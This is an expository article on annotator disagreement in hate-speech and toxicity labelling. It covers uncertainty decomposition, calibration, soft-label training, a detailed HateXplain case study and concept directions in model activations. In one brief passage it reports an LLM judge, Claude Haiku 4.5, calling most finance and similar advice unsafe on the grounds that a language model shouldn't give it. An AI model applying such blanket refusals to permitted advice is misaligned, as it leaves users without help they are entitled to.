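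Suppose the news site uses an OpenAI model to label comments and gives it the site's policy. Under the Model Spec, developers can direct the model within OpenAI's limits, so the policy becomes the standard and "offensive" is the right answer. If a user simply asks the model whether the festival comment is hate speech, the Model Spec's five values don't clearly support any one label. Honesty would be a reason to mention that people disagree. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant social norms, but the ten annotators seem to differ about what those norms are.

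In prescriptive labelling, a gap like this is a fault in the guidelines. OpenAI leaves some gaps on purpose, and Dworkin's distinction between concepts and conceptions helps explain why. An instruction to act with care appeals to a concept, and the model has to work out what care requires in cases that OpenAI never considered. The news site's rule about nationality and religion sets out one conception of hate speech. The rule gives a definite answer on the festival comment, but it would also allow a vicious attack on "these people".

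Examples could narrow the gap by showing how to apply the values. But Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because their answers are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Public opinion could also provide guidance. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how models should behave. Their views largely matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes to it where they differed.

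OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. When a model gives a questionable answer about a contested category, it may have failed to learn the spec, or it may have applied the spec in a way that some experts would defend.

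## Telling a model's uncertainty from people's disagreement in its outputs

Three models can give the same comment a 50 per cent chance of being toxic for different reasons. An informed model has learned that about half of people would call the comment toxic. An uninformed model has not learned enough to tell whether everyone or nobody would call it toxic. A midway model has learned a concept of toxicity that falls between the ones people use.

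A model could form a midway concept by averaging two standards. Suppose half the annotators judge comments as Ana does, by how badly they attack a community, and the other half judge as Carla does, by how abusive the wording is. The model scores every comment from 0 to 1 on both and gives the average as its probability that the comment is toxic. A polite proposal to remove the immigrant families scores 1 for attack and 0 for abuse, so the model gives it 50 per cent, which matches the even split among annotators. A mildly rude grumble about the community that scores 0.5 on both also gets 50 per cent, but nobody would call it toxic because it is too mild by either standard.

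We can tell the three models apart from a large batch of comments, but not from a single one. Suppose two randomly chosen people label each comment to which a model gave 50 per cent. For the informed model, they will disagree on about half of the comments. For the uninformed model, they will never disagree, because the batch mixes comments that everyone finds toxic with comments that nobody does. For the midway model, they will disagree on about half of the polite proposals and none of the mild grumbles.

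*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about X-rays. If a model gives a scan a 50 per cent chance of showing a bone that needs a cast, either the scan is ambiguous or the model can't tell clear positives from clear negatives. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both situations, so more scans can't distinguish them. A second doctor's opinion on each scan can, because doctors will often disagree about ambiguous scans but agree about clear ones.

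The share of pairs that disagree also measures how much of the uncertainty comes from people. If people were evenly divided on every comment in the batch, half the pairs would disagree. If only 30 per cent do, then by one standard measure 60 per cent of the model's uncertainty (0.3/0.5) reflects disagreement between people, and the rest reflects what the model failed to learn. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that two labels per item are enough for this measure. The measure describes the whole batch, and two labels still reveal very little about any single comment.

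The calculation also requires a new random pair of labellers for each comment. If Ana and Carla labelled the whole batch, they would disagree about every polite proposal instead of half of them.

### Dividing uncertainty into two parts

Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the data and epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. To estimate the two parts without collecting extra labels, they often train several plausible models, known as an ensemble, and compare their predictions:

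total entropy = average entropy across the models + disagreement between the models

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The total is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction. The table applies the formula to three ensembles of ten models, all of which give an average of 50 per cent.

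| What the ten models predict | Total | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five say 0.2, five say 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Five say 0, five say 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If all ten models output 0.5, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to the data, as it should for a comment that divides people. If five output 0 and five output 1, the formula attributes all the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge, because each prediction is certain but the predictions conflict.

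The formula works only if the models' outputs differ wherever the models have learned a concept poorly. Ten models trained on the same labels could easily learn the same midway concept. All ten would then output 0.5 for the mild grumble, and the formula would wrongly indicate that people disagree about it.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, found a similar failure with CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each sorted by more than 50 people into categories such as cat and dog. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its own error, measured as the squared gap between its predictions and the annotators' proportions, at 0.014. The real error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding categories and scrambling the middle of each picture, the real error rose to 0.148, but the ensemble's estimate stayed at 0.014.

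Their alternative is to train a model on pairs of labels and let it see one person's label before it predicts the next person's. If the model has learned that half of people call a comment toxic, one person's "toxic" tells it nothing new, and its prediction for the next person stays at 50 per cent. If it can't tell a comment that everyone finds toxic from one that nobody does, a single "toxic" settles the matter and the prediction jumps to 100 per cent. The size of the jump gives an estimate of the model's error:

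expected squared error = p × (p after seeing the label − p)

That is 0 for the informed model (0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5)) and 0.25 for the uninformed one (0.5 × (1 − 0.5)). The best version in the experiment estimated its error at 0.054 on the ordinary pictures and 0.153 on the harder ones. The actual errors were 0.052 and 0.150. The method needs at least two labels for each training item, so it can't be used with a dataset that keeps only majority labels.

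### When disagreement is reducible

Disagreement between people creates aleatoric uncertainty, which textbooks often describe as irreducible because a better model can't remove it. Knowing who is answering can reduce it, though. If a model sees only the polite proposal to remove the families, the best it can do is predict a 50 per cent chance of a "yes". If it is also told that Ana is the annotator, a good model could be nearly certain of a "yes". Knowing the annotator usually helps less than this, as Fleisig and colleagues found when they gave a model people's backgrounds and survey answers. Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect information about annotators, because people contradict themselves.

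Clearer instructions can also reduce disagreement between annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students label political texts for whether they dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. The students' agreement rose from about 0.27 with the original instructions to 0.64 after the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Much of the apparent uncertainty in the texts had come from the instructions.

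The reference standard also affects how to interpret a model's uncertainty. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dataset whose annotators all apply one prescribed view has, by definition, no uncertainty in its data. So if the news site's written policy is the standard, all of a model's uncertainty about the festival comment is epistemic.

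### Why majority labels are a poor test of confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. Researchers usually count an answer as correct if it matches the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows why this is misleading.

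Suppose that 60 per cent of people would call each of 100 comments toxic, and that enough people have voted on each comment for the majority label to be "toxic" every time. A model that reproduces this split perfectly gives every comment a 60 per cent probability of being toxic. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so it has 100 per cent accuracy but only 60 per cent confidence, a calibration error of 0.40. To remove this error, it would have to express certainty about comments that divide people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which a model picks the majority label with 100 per cent confidence on an item that splits people 60–40. That model has no calibration error, but its output does not show that anyone disagreed.

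Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on part of ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per sentence pair. Predictions that matched the votes exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an older language model they had trained for the task. They then applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that adjusts how extreme all of a model's probabilities are. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction left fewer predictions very far from the votes, but also fewer very close to them.

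Two measures can replace calibration against the majority. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the share of people who say yes to an item and q the model's probability of yes.

distance = average of |p − q| over all items

variance correlation = correlation between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) across items

With more than two labels, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1. The variance p(1 − p) is 0 when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when opinion is evenly split. The variance correlation therefore shows whether the model is least certain about the items that divide people most.

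Neither variance correlation nor distance is enough alone. Suppose 40 per cent of people call one comment toxic and 50 per cent call another toxic. A model that predicts 10 and 20 per cent has a perfect variance correlation across the pair but badly understates the disagreement. A model that predicts 80 per cent when only 20 per cent of people call a comment toxic matches the variance exactly but gets the majority view wrong. Distance reveals both errors, but a model can have a small average distance and still be wrong about which comments are more divisive.

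Even with better measures, one probability can't show both how people divide and how likely the model is to be wrong. In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues ask whether an even spread over the answers means that all are plausible or that nobody should trust the prediction. They recommend using the probabilities to describe people's answers and a separate component to estimate whether the model is wrong. The informed and uninformed models would then both give 50 per cent, but with different estimates of how likely they are to be wrong.

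### Reasoning models on divisive texts

Ni and colleagues used both measures to test whether reasoning helps language models predict how people will disagree. Their five datasets covered hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot answers, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it with conventional chatbots built on the same base models. The R1 models learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that uses problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. The conventional chatbots learned from human feedback. The models ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

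The results differed greatly depending on whether the researchers asked a model directly what proportion of annotators would say yes, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. On items that strongly divided people, the direct question came closer to the annotators' actual split in 98 per cent of comparisons. Repeated sampling was better at finding the majority label, so a developer who chose a method by that measure would have picked the one that captured less of the disagreement.

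On the divisive items, the R1 models came closer to the human proportions than the conventional models in only 18 per cent of comparisons. Prompting the conventional models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70 per cent of comparisons, so reasoning itself wasn't the cause. The researchers also read the reasoning for 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart had diverged. In 85 per cent of cases, the R1 model's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and presupposed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while its counterpart's reasoning took people's different backgrounds into account.

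These results don't show that the conventional models understood the disagreements. On every divisive item, between a third and a half of annotators had chosen the less popular label, so the correct proportion was always within 17 percentage points of 50. A model that answered 50 per cent every time, without using any information about the items, would have had an average distance of at most 0.167. This would have beaten the language models, whose distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.29 when averaged over model sizes. The R1 models' losses mostly indicate that their answers were too one-sided.

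Ordinary samples, which mix agreed and disputed items, are a better test because giving the same answer every time scores badly on them. On these samples, the R1 models had the smaller distance in 62 per cent of comparisons but the higher variance correlation in only 40 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. For hate speech, the average variance correlation was between 0.36 and 0.42 in every set-up, so all the models could partly predict which posts would divide people. For chatbot helpfulness, it was never above 0.18.

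Showing a model a few labelled examples didn't reliably help. It improved predictions for hate speech but worsened them for helpfulness. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on hateful, offensive and abusive language, and also found that prompts with examples often failed to reproduce the full range of human judgments.

### Training on the votes

Training on people's votes has a more consistent effect. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on either majority labels or soft labels, which record how the votes were split. They used ChaosNLI, politeness ratings from POPQUORN and a selection of CIFAR-10H photographs. Soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent on ChaosNLI and left it unchanged on the other two datasets. They also brought predictions closer to the votes. The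 paper reports an average improvement of 32 per cent, but its detailed results show that figure only for the photographs. The improvement was about 13 per cent for ChaosNLI and 16 per cent for politeness.

Singh and colleagues also measured whether the models were most uncertain where people were most divided. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Kohli reached 0.64 on the same dataset. Singh and colleagues' correlation may have been lower because they trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed language model.

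Part of the benefit of soft labels could come simply from more accurate labels, since collecting more votes often changes the majority label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of the soft labels themselves, using images of digits with about six newly collected labels per image. One set consisted of computer-generated digits designed to be ambiguous, with soft labels that a model had produced. The new votes changed the most popular label for about a third of these digits.

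On the computer-generated digits that divided the annotators, switching to the new majority labels raised the accuracy of three small networks by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points. Switching from those to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. On digits that all the annotators agreed about, the new majority labels helped more than the soft labels, adding 9 to 15 points compared with 4 to 7. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of what models learn from disagreement unless researchers report it separately for disputed items.

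The results also depended on whether the soft labels expressed people's uncertainty or a model's. When one network was trained on human soft labels, its confidence had a correlation of −0.72 with the share of annotators who were unsure, meaning that it was less confident where more people hesitated. The correlation was −0.38 with majority labels and only −0.10 with soft labels produced by a model. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to language, where ambiguity takes other forms. Blurred digits also differ from contested categories, because the person who wrote a blurred 7 meant one particular digit.

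*Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the confidence that a language model states in words. In the first of two training phases, the model learns to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score. GPT-4o wrote the example explanations after seeing the votes, covering why the label fits and why people might disagree. Texts people agree on count for more when the model learns labels, and disputed texts count for more when it learns explanations. In the second phase, the model writes several answers to each text and receives a reward for a good explanation and for a confidence score close to the vote.

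The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the offensive tweets in MD-Agreement.

| Training | Accuracy | Distance from votes | Correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.269 | 0.577 |
| Majority labels only | 81.7% | 0.196 | 0.627 |
| Labels, explanations and confidence | 80.4% | 0.173 | 0.671 |
| Both phases | 83.6% | 0.160 | 0.749 |

Training on majority labels alone pushed many probabilities towards 0 or 1, even for tweets that divided the annotators. The full method reduced this overconfidence without lowering accuracy. However, the table correlates the model's probability for each tweet with the share of people who found it offensive, so much of the correlation comes from predicting the majority label correctly. It isn't a correlation between variances, and it doesn't show how well the model identifies divisive tweets.

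The skill also transferred poorly between tasks. A model trained in both phases on sarcasm was more accurate on the offensive tweets than the untrained model and had a smaller distance (0.228), but its correlation with the votes was lower (0.532). Because the method rewards confidence scores that match the vote, users can no longer tell from the score whether the model itself may be wrong, since a stated confidence of 60 per cent could come from either the informed model or the uninformed one.

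### Hard for people and hard for models

If a model is least certain, or most often wrong, on the texts people disagree about, it may seem to have copied their disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence that models and people find the same texts hard. They had three doctoral students and 13 language models repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, all following the same written instructions. Each task had 100 texts, and the subjects included taxes, gun control and moral rhetoric.

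To see whether the models had trouble with the same texts as people, the researchers compared the models' labels with one student's, separating texts on which the other two students agreed from those on which they didn't. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models matched that student about 89 per cent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 per cent when they didn't. In the other seven studies, the figures were 81 and 65 per cent. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts that split the students. In the first group of studies, two models picked at random gave different labels to about 8 per cent of the texts on which the students were unanimous and 25 per cent of those on which they split.

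The researchers conclude that much of the disagreement between models and people comes from ambiguous texts or instructions, and that a model's label shouldn't automatically count as an error when it differs from a person's. The drop from 89 to 66 per cent supports this only in part, because nobody can reliably predict one person's label on a text that divides people. The rise in disagreement between the models is better evidence, because the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

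But a classifier can be less certain about posts that people disagree on without being trained on that disagreement. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers only on the majority labels from three datasets of offensive or hateful posts, including MD-Agreement, so the classifiers had no information about how the votes were split. During training, the classifiers tended to give a post's majority label more probability when more of the annotators had agreed on it, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45.

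A classifier could be less certain about posts that divide people without any knowledge of how they voted. Such a post often has features of both categories, so the classifier places it near the boundary between them. Its majority label also depends partly on chance, so the classifier is trained on conflicting labels for similar texts and can't become confident about either label.

A model's verdicts can also vary for reasons that have little to do with human opinion. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to judge a chatbot's advice in regulated fields such as finance, then translated the advice into five languages and asked again. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether the advice was safe matched across languages about 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4o Mini's always matched,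 but only because it gave every piece of advice the same verdict. The models also interpreted "safe" differently. Haiku called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

If a model changes its answer when a text is reworded but keeps the same meaning, the model may be uninformed, or the text may be one that people disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models were more sensitive to small changes in the instructions on texts that split people. To interpret a changed answer, researchers would have to show people the reworded version too and see whether their votes also changed.

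A stricter test compares how the model and the annotators divide their answers among the labels. Suppose a model gives the festival comment 50 per cent for hate speech, 10 per cent for offensive and 40 per cent for neither, while the annotators' proportions were 50, 40 and 10. The model has the same top answer and the same entropy as the annotators, so a test of shared difficulty would not detect a problem. But most of the annotators who rejected "hate speech" thought the comment offensive, while the model gives most of its remaining probability to "neither". This mismatch shows up as a distance of 0.3 between the model's probabilities and the votes.

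With only two labels, a single item can't show much about direction, because a model that doubts the majority's label can only favour the minority's. Researchers then have to look for patterns across many items. Human dissenters usually include some who are stricter than the majority and some who are more lenient. Models that flag comments more readily than the median annotator, like those Sachdeva and Boudol tested, could be unsure about the same comments as people and still err mostly on the strict side. The midway model errs instead on comments that are moderately bad in both respects and that people agree about, a pattern that none of these experiments checked for.

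A model's errors can match people's disagreement because both have a common cause, such as an ambiguous text. To show that a model learned a disagreement from its annotators, researchers need to change the votes it trains on and check whether its predictions change accordingly. A comparison by Singh and colleagues on ChaosNLI comes close to this test. Models trained only on majority labels already had a correlation of 0.13 with the annotators' uncertainty. Training on the divided votes raised the correlation to 0.28, and only that increase can be attributed to the votes.

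## A worked case: hate speech and offensive language

In 2017, many hate speech classifiers treated hate speech and merely offensive language as one category. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, objected that this wrongly labeled people as hate speakers when they were only swearing or quoting rap lyrics. They built a dataset with separate labels for hate speech and offensive language.

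They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or is meant to be derogatory, to humiliate or to insult its members. Annotators read this definition and a longer explanation, which warned that an offensive word doesn't by itself make a tweet hateful. At least three people then labelled each of 24,802 tweets, all containing terms from an online list of hate speech vocabulary.

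| Label | Chosen by a majority | Chosen unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% of tweets | 1.3% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Annotators were unanimous about only a quarter of the tweets that the majority called hate speech, compared with about 70 per cent of those in each of the other two categories. The crowdsourcing company reported 92 per cent agreement overall, but this is little evidence of agreement about hate speech because so few tweets received that label.

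The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that relied mainly on the words and short phrases in each tweet. It correctly labelled 61 per cent of the hate speech, but only 44 per cent of the tweets it flagged as hate speech had that majority label. The second figure is low largely because hate speech was rare. The classifier mislabelled about 5 per cent of the offensive tweets as hate speech, but there were fifteen times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones, so these errors outnumbered the hateful tweets it labelled correctly.

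The annotators made some of the errors. The tweets they mislabelled as hate speech included one that used a vulgar word about curiosity and another that attacked an American football team for having a slur as its name. Davidson and colleagues suspect that annotators skimmed the tweets for hateful-looking words. Annotators also tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as only offensive. A classifier that learned this pattern would copy its annotators accurately, even though the definition of hate speech they were given covers insults to women as a group.

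A word-counting classifier from 2017 says almost nothing about what current models can distinguish. The three categories have lasted longer, because HateXplain adopted them.

### Three ways of training on three votes

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, each labelled by three annotators. They tested 621 people in a pilot and kept 253. They calculated agreement between annotators as 0.46, while Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 0.42 in *Disagreeing Rationales*. The sample entry in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hatexplain* is a complaint about trainee doctors that contains a racial slur. Two annotators labelled the post hate speech and one labelled it offensive.

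Mathew and colleagues excluded the 919 posts on which all three annotators chose different labels. The training, validation and test sets listed by TensorFlow add up to the remaining 19,229. Every disputed post in these sets therefore has a two-to-one vote, and its majority label would have been different if one of the two had sided with the dissenter.

In June 2026, Muhumuza and colleagues used these portions to test whether models can handle disputed posts. They trained BERT in three ways: on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. The third model's answer was the average of its 106 outputs. In the table below, accuracy means agreement with the majority label, and boundary posts are the 42.6 per cent of disputed test posts on which annotators split only between hate speech and offensive.

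| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Boundary posts | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Disputed, majority "hate speech" | 74.3% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Disputed, majority "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in errors on boundary posts | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

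Scores on agreed and disputed posts differ by 22 to 28 percentage points, a gap that isn't visible in the overall scores. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority voting presents a contested judgment as a fact, that models learn this false certainty, and that only a change in how people label the data can fix the problem. They may be right about the labels, but their evidence is weaker than it looks in several places.

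### Does disagreement gather at the boundary?

Muhumuza and colleagues support their claim that disagreement varies with a post's majority label by using a chi-square test, which checks whether differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. Annotators disagreed about 67.9 per cent of the posts with an "offensive" majority, 50.5 per cent of those with a "hate speech" majority and 35.5 per cent of those with a "normal" majority. Chance can't plausibly explain differences that large.

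However, the test ignores which label the dissenter chose. If everyone who dissented from an "offensive" majority had voted "normal", the result would have been the same, even though hardly any of the disagreement would have been about what counts as hate speech.

In the published counts, 672 of the disputed test posts had a majority for "hate speech" or "offensive". The dissenter chose the other of those two labels on 405 posts and "normal" on 267. If dissenters had picked at random between the two remaining labels, they would have chosen each about 336 times. The tendency to choose between "hate speech" and "offensive" is therefore too large to be due to chance, but it is fairly modest. More than half of all the disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal".

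Even a strong concentration of disagreement between adjacent categories wouldn't show that people's values differ. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people who labelled images for cloud cover also disagreed mainly about adjacent categories. When the reference label was "cloudy", 59 per cent of their votes went to the next category, "obscured", and only 21 per cent to "cloudy". This pattern is likely with any ordered categories, because the hardest cases lie near the boundaries between them.

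### The test for misreading

Annotators might also have disagreed because some of them misread the posts. To test this, Muhumuza and colleagues used the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted as reasons for a label. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. If one person highlights "Go home already" in the festival comment and another highlights only "Go home", the overlap is two words out of three, or 0.67.

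On boundary posts, 58.2 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels had an overlap above 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and many highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be chance. Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people who were misreading posts would not have highlighted the same words, so the disagreement probably comes from different thresholds.

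The way Mathew and colleagues collected the highlights weakens this argument. They asked for highlights only after the vote, as reasons that could justify the final label, and couldn't always get them from the original annotator. If the majority voted "hate speech", an annotator who had voted "offensive" may have been highlighting reasons for a label they rejected, or someone else may have done the highlighting. The published data give an annotator number for each label but not for each highlight, so matching the two requires an assumption about their order.

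Shared highlights also don't rule out the mistake that Davidson and colleagues suspected. An annotator who skims for slurs will highlight the slur, and so will one who reads carefully and concludes that the writer was quoting somebody. At most, the overlap is evidence that the annotators looked at the post and didn't click at random.

Rereading the posts suggests that labelling mistakes are common. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025), a classifier disagreed with the majority label on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that insulted people for their identity. Without these posts, the classifier's accuracy rose from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent.

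That rise was inevitable, since the researchers reviewed only posts the classifier had got "wrong" and then removed more than half of them. They also concede that some of the labels may reflect legitimate disagreement. HateXplain's annotators had no second round like VariErr's in which to reject their own labels, so there is no basis for choosing between their opinion and the reviewers'.

### The best possible score on a split vote

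Suppose that a share p of people would call a certain post hate speech and everyone else would call it offensive. Three people chosen at random vote on it. The chances of the two possible splits are

two votes for hate speech, one for offensive: 3p²(1 − p)

one vote for hate speech, two for offensive: 3p(1 − p)²

Once we know that the vote was split, the probability that the majority chose hate speech is

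3p²(1 − p) / [3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²] = p

No model can do better than to give the answer that more people would give, which matches the majority label with probability max(p, 1 − p). If 60 per cent of people would call the post hate speech, a model that labels it hate speech will be right 60 per cent of the time. The first two models scored 59.5 and 60.5 per cent on boundary posts.

The same model would do better if the three annotators happened to agree. A unanimous vote on this post is for hate speech with probability

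p³ / [p³ + (1 − p)³]

which is 77 per cent when p is 0.6. So a perfectly informed model, judging posts that all divide the public equally, would score 77 per cent on the agreed posts and 60 per cent on the disputed ones. The gap of 17 points would come entirely from who happened to vote.

Real posts don't all divide people 60–40, so the table gives the two extremes for a two-label dataset in which half the posts are disputed, roughly as in HateXplain.

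| How the public divides | Best score, agreed posts | Best score, disputed posts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79–21 on every post | 98% | 79% | 19 points |
| 50–50 on two thirds of posts, unanimous on the rest | 83% | 50% | 33 points |

A perfect model would therefore show a gap of at least 19 points, so the 22-point gap that Muhumuza and colleagues found does not by itself show whether their models failed. Since one model scored about 60 per cent on boundary posts, the highest possible accuracy on them is probably at least that, but it could be as high as 79 per cent. If it is 60 per cent, the models could not improve on these posts, and if it is 79 per cent, they made nearly twice as many errors as necessary. These limits are approximate because HateXplain has a third label.

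Datasets with more labels per item narrow the range somewhat. On the offensive tweets in MD-Agreement, which have five labels each, Inoshita estimates that at least 41 per cent of an off-the-shelf classifier's errors were unavoidable. Less cautious methods give 62 to 64 per cent.

Careless votes lower the ceiling as much as sincere ones do, but better annotators would raise it only if the votes were careless.

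### What the three models failed to do

Muhumuza and colleagues object to majority labels, yet they judge all three models by how well the models match those labels. Soft labels had little chance of helping by that measure, because a model that learns that 60 per cent of people would say "hate speech" gives the same top answer as one that learns only the majority label. Muscato and colleagues also compared models with the full vote on HateXplain. With one training method, soft labels reduced the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the votes from 0.180 to 0.118, while accuracy barely changed (69.6 against 68.7 per cent). With another, the mismatch rose slightly, from 0.125 to 0.139, so soft labels didn't always help even by this more suitable measure.

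A classifier that matched every majority label would still contradict one annotator in three on every post where the vote was two to one. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimated how much this matters for toxic comments. They used repeated questions to estimate how often people depart from their own usual answer, removed that inconsistency, and compared predictions with each annotator's usual answer. A classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would score only 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

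The third model scored only 24.5 per cent on "offensive" majorities, but the published figures imply that accuracy on disputed posts with a "normal" majority rose from about 57 per cent for the first model to about 71 for the third. The third model seems to have avoided the middle category, which is a change in where it drew the boundaries between categories more than a general loss of ability. Averaging the 106 outputs also works against the purpose of having them, because it can hide a minority view that individual outputs have learned, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. Every disputed label rests on one vote, so small differences between the models mean little. *STABLEVAL* (2026) proves that such labels can make the ranking of systems change when different annotators vote.

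Their finding about confidence is better supported, though an average confidence of 0.710 on errors doesn't establish overconfidence. If 71 per cent of people would call a post "hate speech", a well-calibrated model would give that label a probability of 0.71, even when two of the three annotators chose "offensive" and the prediction counted as an error. The first model's accuracy of only 59.5 per cent on boundary posts is stronger evidence. If the model was at least as confident when right as when wrong, as is usual, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at least 11 percentage points.

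The third model's lower figure, 0.495, is harder to interpret because an average of 106 conflicting outputs tends to be less extreme than any one of them, whatever the post. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest using low confidence to send contested posts to a human moderator, but the comparison covers only errors on boundary posts. If the model's confidence was equally low for posts on which everyone agrees, it would not help a moderator find the disputed ones.

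### What more votes could settle

The votes alone can't show whether annotators disagreed because they had different thresholds, understood the labels in different senses, or made mistakes. HateXplain could provide some evidence about thresholds, because it identifies annotators by number and each labelled about 240 posts on average. If the same people regularly chose "hate speech" where others chose "offensive", that would support the threshold explanation better than the highlights do.

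The dataset records which community a post targets but nothing about who the annotators are. We therefore can't tell whether Black annotators were outvoted on the post about trainee doctors, or whether the dissenter lacked the experience to recognise the prejudice, as Cercas Curry and colleagues would suspect. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators from the targeted communities and giving them proper pay, content warnings and psychological support, since the work exposes them to abuse aimed at people like themselves.

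Collecting enough votes on the contested posts would be fairly cheap. Fifty new labels for each of the 405 boundary posts would make 20,250, about a third of the number HateXplain already contains. Researchers could then estimate the ceiling on accuracy to within a few points and see how much of the models' 40 per cent error rate on those posts a better model could remove.

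## How overlap between concepts is measured inside a model

Researchers examine a model's activations to find out whether it represents "hateful" and "offensive" separately. Its answers don't show this, because a model that clearly distinguishes the two internally may still give the festival comment similar probabilities for both if it has learned that people disagree about such comments.

### From activations to angles

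A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers with 2,048 numbers in each list. Researchers often pick one layer and average its lists over the whole text to represent the text as a single point in 2,048-dimensional space.

To locate a concept in this space, they need texts that express it and a contrast set of texts that don't. The simplest method, called difference of means, subtracts one average from the other:

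direction = average activation of the concept's texts − average activation of the contrast set

Another method is to train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart. The probe computes

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the text's list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. To get w·x, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. After training, researchers use w as the concept's direction. The two methods can give different directions, because a difference of means includes every average difference between the two sets, while a probe concentrates on the differences that help it sort the examples.

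The usual measure of overlap between two directions, u and v, is their cosine similarity:

cosine = u·v / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions rarely have a cosine further than 0.05 from zero, so even 0.2 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Suppose a model had only two activations per text, with these averages:

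| Texts | Average activations |
|---|---|
| Neutral | (1, 1) |
| Hateful | (5, 4) |
| Offensive | (6, 1) |

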